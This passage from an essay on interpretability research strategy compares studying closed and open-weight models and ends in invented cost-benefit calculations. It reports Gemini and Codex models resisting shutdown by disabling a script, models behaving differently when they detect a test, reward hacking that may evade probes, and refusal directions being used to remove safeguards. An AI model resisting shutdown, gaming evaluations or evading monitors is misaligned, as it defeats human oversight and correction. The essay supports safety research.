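Outside researchers can also find out where in training a problem begins, if the developer publishes enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the open-weight Qwen3 and Olmo3 families to study the same problem Anthropic had found in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers trained probes to distinguish tests from ordinary use, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Steering towards "test" made the models more likely to say they were being tested. On the automatic judge's scale, the largest increase was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 reasoning model but only 0.2 for the 32-billion-weight one. Qwen3-32B sometimes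 returned empty replies when the steering was too strong.

The analysis was repeated at four stages of Olmo3's training. The results suggest that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, is central to shaping how the model represents tests. Olmo's developer could therefore try changing that stage, and anyone who trains a similar model could check whether the same is true of theirs. The results do not yet show that different examples would produce a model whose behaviour in tests is more informative.

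Developers of any kind of model could use better tools during training. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task, and uses probes to detect it in real time. A Chinese laboratory training its next open-weight model could use this approach just as OpenAI could, and if the approach led to a better model, every later copy would share the improvement.

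However, the outcome depends on how the developer uses the probe. If it only raises an alarm, people can investigate and fix the faulty task. If the developer instead penalises the model whenever the probe fires, the model might stop reward hacking, or might learn to do it in a way the probe doesn't detect. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* lists this as an unsolved problem.

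Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their training code and finished autoencoders for popular open models. As with the Jacobian lens, a host or university can use these to study a model that Anthropic isn't responsible for and doesn't earn money from.

### When an explanation helps the wrong people

To explain how a safeguard works, researchers usually have to identify what it depends on. That knowledge can help defenders strengthen the safeguard, but it can also help others remove it. Barez and colleagues discuss malicious exploitation as a risk of interpretability. The standard example is the discovery that refusals in many chat models depend on a single direction, which people soon used to make models that rarely refuse.

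This risk is greater for open-weight models because anyone with a copy of one, such as Qwen, can change it directly, and the change will remain whatever researchers discover later. Someone who reads about a mechanism in Claude cannot edit Claude, although the knowledge might help them write prompts that avoid the mechanism.

The additional harm is easy to exaggerate, though, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance, which requires no understanding of its internals. A published explanation makes removing them easier and may let people preserve more of the model's ability. An explanation would do more harm if it revealed a weakness in a safeguard that otherwise worked well, such as a method for preventing a model from learning dangerous biology.

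Defenders of open publication reply that secrecy also prevents honest researchers from finding weaknesses. A safeguard that only its makers have tested may fail the first time a determined attacker tries to break it. When researchers publish the method and the model is available, other teams can reproduce the result, find its limits and suggest improvements. Developers also learned from the discovery about refusals that their safety training was shallow, which was unwelcome news but something they needed to know.

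This reply is strongest for general methods and for weaknesses that attackers probably already know about, and weaker for the details of a particular defence. Kramár and colleagues published their probe designs and error rates, which other developers need, but nobody outside Google needs the exact numbers and threshold of the probe that protects Gemini. A host of an open-weight model can likewise use a public design and keep its own probe private. Developers can't keep a safeguard private in this way if they build it into the published weights, so they should assume that attackers will study it.

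### How much use one fix reaches

A fix to a closed model reaches all of that model's users, often within hours and without customers having to do anything, but it doesn't reach other companies' models. How far a fix reaches in an open-weight model depends on who makes the fix.

| Who acts | What they can do | Whose use it reaches | Whose use it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developer | Retrain, monitor or delay release | Everyone who uses the model | Users of other companies' models |
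| Open-weight developer before release | Retrain or delay publication | Everyone who downloads the model | People who later undo the change |
| Open-weight developer in the next version | Retrain | Those who upgrade | Those who keep the old copy |
| Host | Run probes and block accounts | Its own customers | Other hosts and private machines |
| Business | Run probes or change its own copy | Users of its product | Everyone else |

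Suppose that hosts handle 60% of an open-weight model's use, and that hosts with half of that traffic install a good probe. The other 40% takes place on private machines, whose owners install it for one-twentieth of their use. The probe then covers

(0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.30 + 0.02 = 32% of use.

That is a fair estimate of its reach for accidental harms, such as bad advice, which happen roughly wherever people use the model. Deliberate misuse is different. If 80% of it takes place on private machines and none of those users install the probe, the probe covers only half of the remaining 20%, or 10%. Even if every host installed it, it would cover 20% of the misuse. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how misuse divides between hosts and private machines.)

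The amount of misuse a probe prevents depends on its detection rate as well as its coverage. Google's probe missed a quarter of attacks spread over several turns. At that miss rate, a probe with 10% coverage would stop about 7.5% of misuse, while one with full coverage on a closed model would stop about 75%. If half of the attackers it stopped then moved to an open-weight model and succeeded there, the net reduction would be about 38%.

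A fix in a model's next version will reach most ordinary use within a few months if customers move to that version. On Vercel's gateway, the use of a model halves about every six weeks, so only about a quarter remains after twelve. The exceptions are companies that rarely change their products and criminals who are satisfied with the old version.

Fixes made before release therefore seem especially valuable for open-weight models. They reach every host and every private copy by default, and many users will never have a reason to undo them. If an interpretability team helped Alibaba or DeepSeek discover before release that a model tends to write insecure code, and the developer acted on the finding, the fix could cover more of the model's use than a change made by any single host.

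### How far outsiders can check a laboratory's claims

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Sonnet 4.5 experiment without the company's help. Apollo could say that evaluation awareness might have affected its results, but not how much. Britain's AISI faced a similar limit when it tested a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI's researchers scanned the model's replies and written reasoning for signs that it thought it was in a test. This method can detect awareness that a model expresses, but not the unexpressed kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for in activations.

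A test that relies on a model's cooperation has the same weakness whether a company or a government runs it. But Anthropic can switch to another method, while its outside testers need permission to do so. In the OpenAI investigation, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days on site but could not send any questions to the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Embedded evaluators may help if developers let them read activations and publish what they find.

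Outsiders can check some things indirectly by applying a laboratory's method to an open-weight model, as researchers did with a similar kind of steering on Qwen3 and Olmo3. If the method works there, Anthropic's account of what it did to Claude becomes more believable. Outsiders still have to take the 8% figure on trust, because it depends on Claude's activations and on the particular honeypots used.

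A company might also publish unwelcome results, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so. It disclosed that its own tests had given a flattering score, and later that its audits had missed a serious problem. These admissions make its other claims more credible, but they don't show what it chose to leave out.

A sceptical researcher can check a finding about an open-weight model by downloading the same version, running the same code and looking for mistakes. They can also test the finding on prompts the original team never considered. This is a large advantage for science, and it applies to any claim about the published weights.

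Anyone can download an open-weight model, but downloading it doesn't reveal how a company runs its own copy. If a host announces that a probe screens every request to its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, customers can't see whether the probe is running, what threshold the host has set or what happens after an alarm. They can send test requests and see which ones the host blocks, as they could with Gemini. To verify more, an auditor would need access to the host's servers.

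## How should researchers, laboratories and funders divide their effort?

Outsiders have difficulty studying closed models, and open-weight models are hard to repair once people have copied them. Researchers disagree about which problem is worse, and some think much of the funding should go to other kinds of safety work.

### Starting with the frontier

People inside the big laboratories have the clearest reason to study frontier models, because they have to explain those models' misbehaviour. That is largely why Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed its priorities. Nanda, Smith and six colleagues give a more general argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post about a similar change at Google DeepMind. They want to prepare for models far more capable than today's, which nobody can study yet, so they look for current models that already show the behaviour they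 worry about. They consider Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of the best available stand-ins for a future model that acts differently when tested. Researchers had predicted that behaviour for years but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025.

They don't recommend toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small for exploration, because these models differ so much from frontier models that a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that exists nowhere else. They accept that some projects on tiny models are excellent, but they want a stronger justification for such projects.

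This is a good argument for studying recent, capable models, but they don't have to be closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trails the best closed models by about three months, would meet most of the requirements.

Researchers also don't always use white-box access when they have it. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model encountered information that it would soon be shut down and could disable the script responsible. It sometimes disabled the script even after being instructed to allow the shutdown. White-box methods required substantial resources on a model of that size, so the team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model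 always complied.

The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could only speculate about why, because those models are closed. Researchers at one frontier laboratory don't have internal access to the others' closed models, so the frontier models they study are usually their employer's.

### Starting with popular open-weight models

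Few people have argued that interpretability researchers should put popular open-weight models first. The closest argument is a broader call for research on the risks of these models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing those risks as an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer controls them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for them.

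The best reason for outside researchers to start with widely used open-weight models is that few others have an incentive to study them. Anthropic will pay people to study Claude regardless of what university researchers do, but hardly anyone has a similar reason to study a copy of DeepSeek that an American company uses to write code. One more researcher may therefore contribute more by studying open-weight models.

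Open-weight models may also fail more often per use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. However, the comparison mixes models of different ages and sizes, and an old version of GPT-3.5, a proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%. The benchmark also covers only robot control, so its results may not hold for coding agents or chatbots.

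The main objection to studying open-weight models is that a fix to one often reaches only a minority of its use. It is also unclear how much harm these models add, since a criminal who couldn't download one might use a closed model instead. And the most popular model is a poor target for a year-long project when customers switch to another within weeks.

### Letting each group use its advantage

In economics, a group has a comparative advantage in a type of work if it gives up less to do that work than other groups would, even if others are better at it.

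As an invented example, suppose that in a year a laboratory team could complete either six audits of a closed model or six studies of an open-weight one, while a university group could complete either one audit or four studies. The laboratory team is faster at both. If each group divides its year evenly between audits and studies, together they finish 3.5 audits and 5 studies. If the university group does only studies and the laboratory team does five audits and one study, they finish 5 audits and 5 studies. They complete 1.5 more audits without extra work because the university group gives up four studies for each audit it does, while the laboratory team gives up only one.

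Nanda, Smith and colleagues use the term more loosely, for important, neglected problems where interpretability researchers' skills give them an advantage. Those skills include working with activations, explaining one piece of behaviour in depth, and finding explanations nobody had thought to look for. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested, and then a task on a current model that measures progress towards it. They advise trying the simplest methods first, including prompting. They also suggest that researchers exploring without a fixed task stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and check whether they have learned anything they can test.

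They largely left differences in access out of the post, although they say access affects which projects they choose themselves. Having laboratories study closed models and universities study open ones therefore goes beyond their argument, but they provide evidence for this division. They attribute part of the success of Lindsey's team, then five people, to its being among the first to see inside new frontier models and to its access to private training records. In such a setting, even unplanned exploration often turns up something interesting.

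Universities have their own advantages. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined a sample of papers and found that researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them.

To compare a base model with a version trained to reason, researchers need both. Outsiders can download both for several open-weight families but not for Claude. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin made this comparison in a project that the DeepMind team supervised. The two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back over its work. The researchers then had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered much of the reasoning model's performance, which suggests that the training had mainly taught the model when to use abilities it already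 had.

Some critics think this way of choosing projects is a mistake. One commenter on the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that people who plan for impact tend to miss important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Nanda's team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too much of the field already does.

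*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, criticizes the pragmatic approach more sharply. It argues that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet the results have to beat methods that don't require it, so the projects that survive are those that score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. This is a real danger for basic science, but much less of one for researchers who aim to reduce harm, because they should use a prompt if it works as well as a probe.

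### Paying for access

Apollo Research, METR and Transluce have all worked to gain access to companies that keep their models closed. Such efforts could solve a problem that *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes: worries about frontier models motivate much of the field, but most of its methods don't work on closed models.

Developers sometimes agree to more access. After Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems, the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent. Anthropic's announcement mentions transcripts and employees but not activations, so even this unusually broad access may not be enough for interpretability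 research.

Negotiating access to a closed model is also a poor fit for a single research team. The team can spend months negotiating and still be refused, and a successful agreement may cover only one model that customers soon stop using. The benefits are larger if the agreement becomes a template for others or admits any qualified researcher. A funder or a government is better placed to negotiate that kind of agreement because it is under less pressure to publish within the year.

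### Putting less into interpretability

Barez and colleagues warn that heavy spending on interpretability could delay safeguards that work sooner, such as safety training and filters. They want investors to estimate how much extra safety a large project would add compared with other uses of the same money and staff.

Costs rise steeply with model size. Training cross-layer transcoders, which researchers use to trace circuits through many layers, can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with nine billion weights. At $3 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost an affordable $15,000. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, the same work on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $4.7 million.

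Orgad and colleagues list weaknesses in the research itself:

- Reviewers reward new methods more than useful ones. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.
- Many studies use small models and simple tasks, such as predicting a single token.
- Researchers often fail to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, showed that prompting and fine-tuning often work better.
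- People outside the field find the tools hard to use.

These critics work in the field and don't want to abolish it. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge their work partly by what it lets people do. Barez and colleagues expect studying model internals to remain indispensable in the near term, but think better training could eventually reduce the need for it. A harsher critic, who also commented on the DeepMind post, thought the disappointing results were foreseeable and had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems.

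A partial reply is that there isn't much to cut. *Reverse engineering*, a page from a review of AI safety research, estimates that the most ambitious branch of the field employs the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people. Many of them would be less productive in a different specialism. That is a reason to move people gradually, but it doesn't justify continuing to fund projects that a good prompt could replace.

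### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula can show where these positions really disagree:

value per unit cost = harm × share preventable × chance of transfer × reach of the fix / cost.

The numbers that follow are invented. Closed models cause 60 units of harm and open-weight models cause 40. A successful project finds a fix that prevents a tenth of the harm wherever people apply it. "Transfer" is the chance that the finding holds for the model that needs fixing, so it is 1 when researchers study that model directly.

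A project on a closed model costs 3 units, including the negotiations, and its fix reaches 90% of use:

60 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 / 3 = 1.8.

A project on an open-weight model costs 1 unit, and its fix reaches 20% of that model's use:

40 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.8.

The open-weight project may also help the developers of closed models. Let t be the chance that its finding holds for them. Its reach there is 0.5 instead of 0.9, because some developers won't notice the finding or won't act on it:

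60 × 0.1 × t × 0.5 / 1 = 3t.

The open-weight project is better when 0.8 + 3t is greater than 1.8, or when t is above one third. The closed project is worth more than twice as much as the open-weight one if there is no transfer, but with perfect transfer the open-weight project is worth 3.8, more than twice as much as the closed one.

Findings from closed models can also transfer to open-weight ones, as the Jacobian lens did from Claude to Qwen. If they transfer with the same probability t, the closed project gains 40 × 0.1 × t × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.27t. That raises the threshold only from 0.33 to 0.37, because fixes to open-weight models have limited reach.

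#### What reverses the result

Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Closed project | Open-weight project | Open-weight wins when t is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1.8 | 0.8 + 3t | 0.33 |
| Closed models cause 80% of harm | 2.4 | 0.4 + 4t | 0.50 |
| Closed models cause 40% of harm | 1.2 | 1.2 + 2t | 0 |
| Fix reaches 5% of open-weight use | 1.8 | 0.2 + 3t | 0.53 |
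| Fix reaches 60% of open-weight use | 1.8 | 2.4 + 3t | Always wins |
| Outside findings reach 10% of closed use | 1.8 | 0.8 + 0.6t | Never wins |
| Closed project costs 1 | 5.4 | 0.8 + 3t | Never wins |
| Closed project costs 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 + 3t | 0.03 |
| Open-weight project costs 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 + 1.5t | 0.93 |

Two teams can agree about every fact and still be right to study different models, because the effort needed to study a closed model differs between groups. A laboratory team that already has its employer's model may need about as much effort to study it as to study an open-weight one, and then no amount of transfer makes the open-weight project better. An outside team that has to negotiate for a year may need six times as much effort to study the closed model, and then almost any transfer makes the open-weight project better.

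The harm figures are the least certain, because the records depend heavily on who can see the harm. Usage alone would be a poor substitute. Suppose that closed models have 80% of use but open-weight models do three times as much harm per use, roughly the ratio between the two medians in the robot test. The ratio of harm is then 80 to 60, so closed models account for 57% and open-weight models for 43%, which is close to the original assumption.

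The reach of a fix alone can determine whether an open-weight project is an excellent or a poor investment. That reach depends on when the project finishes and whom it is meant to stop. A reach of 60% is plausible if the developer corrects the fault before publishing the weights, while 5% is more likely if the harm comes from criminals with private copies.

The tenth used for "share preventable" in the formula should count only harm that cheaper methods would not have prevented. If prompts and filters would have prevented four-fifths of that harm, both projects lose four-fifths of their value. The choice between them stays the same, but a funder has a much stronger reason to fund neither.

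Finally, the formula does not account for earlier projects. The tenth team to study Qwen will probably learn less than the first, so a sensible funder would support both kinds of project even if one looked better on average.

#### Why a correlation is not a chance of transfer

Chlenski and colleagues found a median squared correlation of 0.404 between open and closed models. It would be a mistake to put that number into the formula and conclude, because it is above one third, that outsiders should study open-weight models.

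That number measures how similar two models' responses are across many questions, whereas t is the chance that a particular finding is true of another model and still helps to prevent harm there. Two models could have a low correlation on reading questions and still share a fault that makes them flatter users. Models with a high correlation could also refuse dangerous requests by quite different mechanisms. The scales differ too, because even shuffled data gave a squared correlation well above zero, while t would be close to zero for a finding that had no bearing on the other model.

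There is also no single t, because methods, findings and trained tools transfer to different degrees.

Researchers could measure t directly by collecting findings from open-weight models, asking a closed developer to test each one, and counting how many hold. The developer would have to reveal only the count, not any circuits. If 8 of 20 findings held, the estimate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If the estimate stayed at 40%, it would take about 200 findings to show that the true rate was above one third.

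### What each group should do

Open-weight models are the better choice for most university groups because access to closed models is expensive. Which open-weight model a group should choose depends on what it wants to learn.

| Aim | Reasonable choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help people who run private or fine-tuned copies | Qwen3.8-27B | It is small, its licence is permissive, and probes often survive fine-tuning |
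| Reduce faults in automated coding | The current DeepSeek Flash model | It handles heavy traffic, much of it through hosts that could run a probe |
| Study a dangerous ability that has already spread | GLM-5.3 | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Learn about closed frontier models | Kimi K3.1 Pro | It is among the closest in ability |
| Trace a habit back through training | Olmo3 | Its developer publishes far more than the weights |
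| Try out a new method quickly | Qwen3.6-27B | Other researchers have released finished tools for it |

A larger model isn't automatically a better surrogate. With the invented numbers, a project on a small model with t at 0.3 is worth 1.7 per unit cost. A model that costs 50% more to study would need a t of 0.58 to match that. A group should therefore have some reason to think its question depends on scale before it moves from Qwen to Kimi. Deception during long tasks might depend on scale, because a small model may be unable to do it at all.

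Teams inside laboratories should mostly study their own models, especially before release, when a finding can still change the training. They can also make outside research more useful with little extra work. If Anthropic or Google tested outsiders' findings on its own models and published the results, the field would learn which kinds of finding transfer. Publishing methods and labelled examples would also help.

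Government institutes should use their bargaining power, which universities lack, to obtain activations from closed models where questioning the model isn't enough. They should also use it to compare models from competing companies, which no laboratory can do with access only to its own models. Institutes are also well placed to analyse what an open-weight model can do after someone has maliciously fine-tuned it, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends as a way to judge the worst case. That may require dangerous data and secure computers, which few universities have. Orgad and colleagues point out that policymakers need summaries of how the whole system behaves, so officials will rarely need a diagram of a circuit.

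Funders can pay for things that no single team has reason to provide. Shared services that host large open-weight models lower costs for everyone, and an access agreement open to any qualified researcher would too. A partnership with an open-weight developer before release could be especially valuable because an early fix would reach everyone who downloads the model, although Alibaba or DeepSeek might be no more willing than OpenAI to show outsiders an unfinished model.

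Funders also have the most to gain from measuring transfer. Suppose a funder has 30 units to spend and thinks t is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. Without more information, open-weight projects would yield 30 × (0.8 + 3 × 0.35) = 55.5 on average, and closed ones 54, so the choice hardly matters. If the funder learned t first, it would choose closed projects if t were 0.1, yielding 1.8 per unit, and open-weight projects if t were 0.6, yielding 2.6. The average yield would rise from 1.85 to 2.2 per unit. On these invented numbers, it would be worth spending up to 4.8 units, about a sixth of the budget, to learn t.
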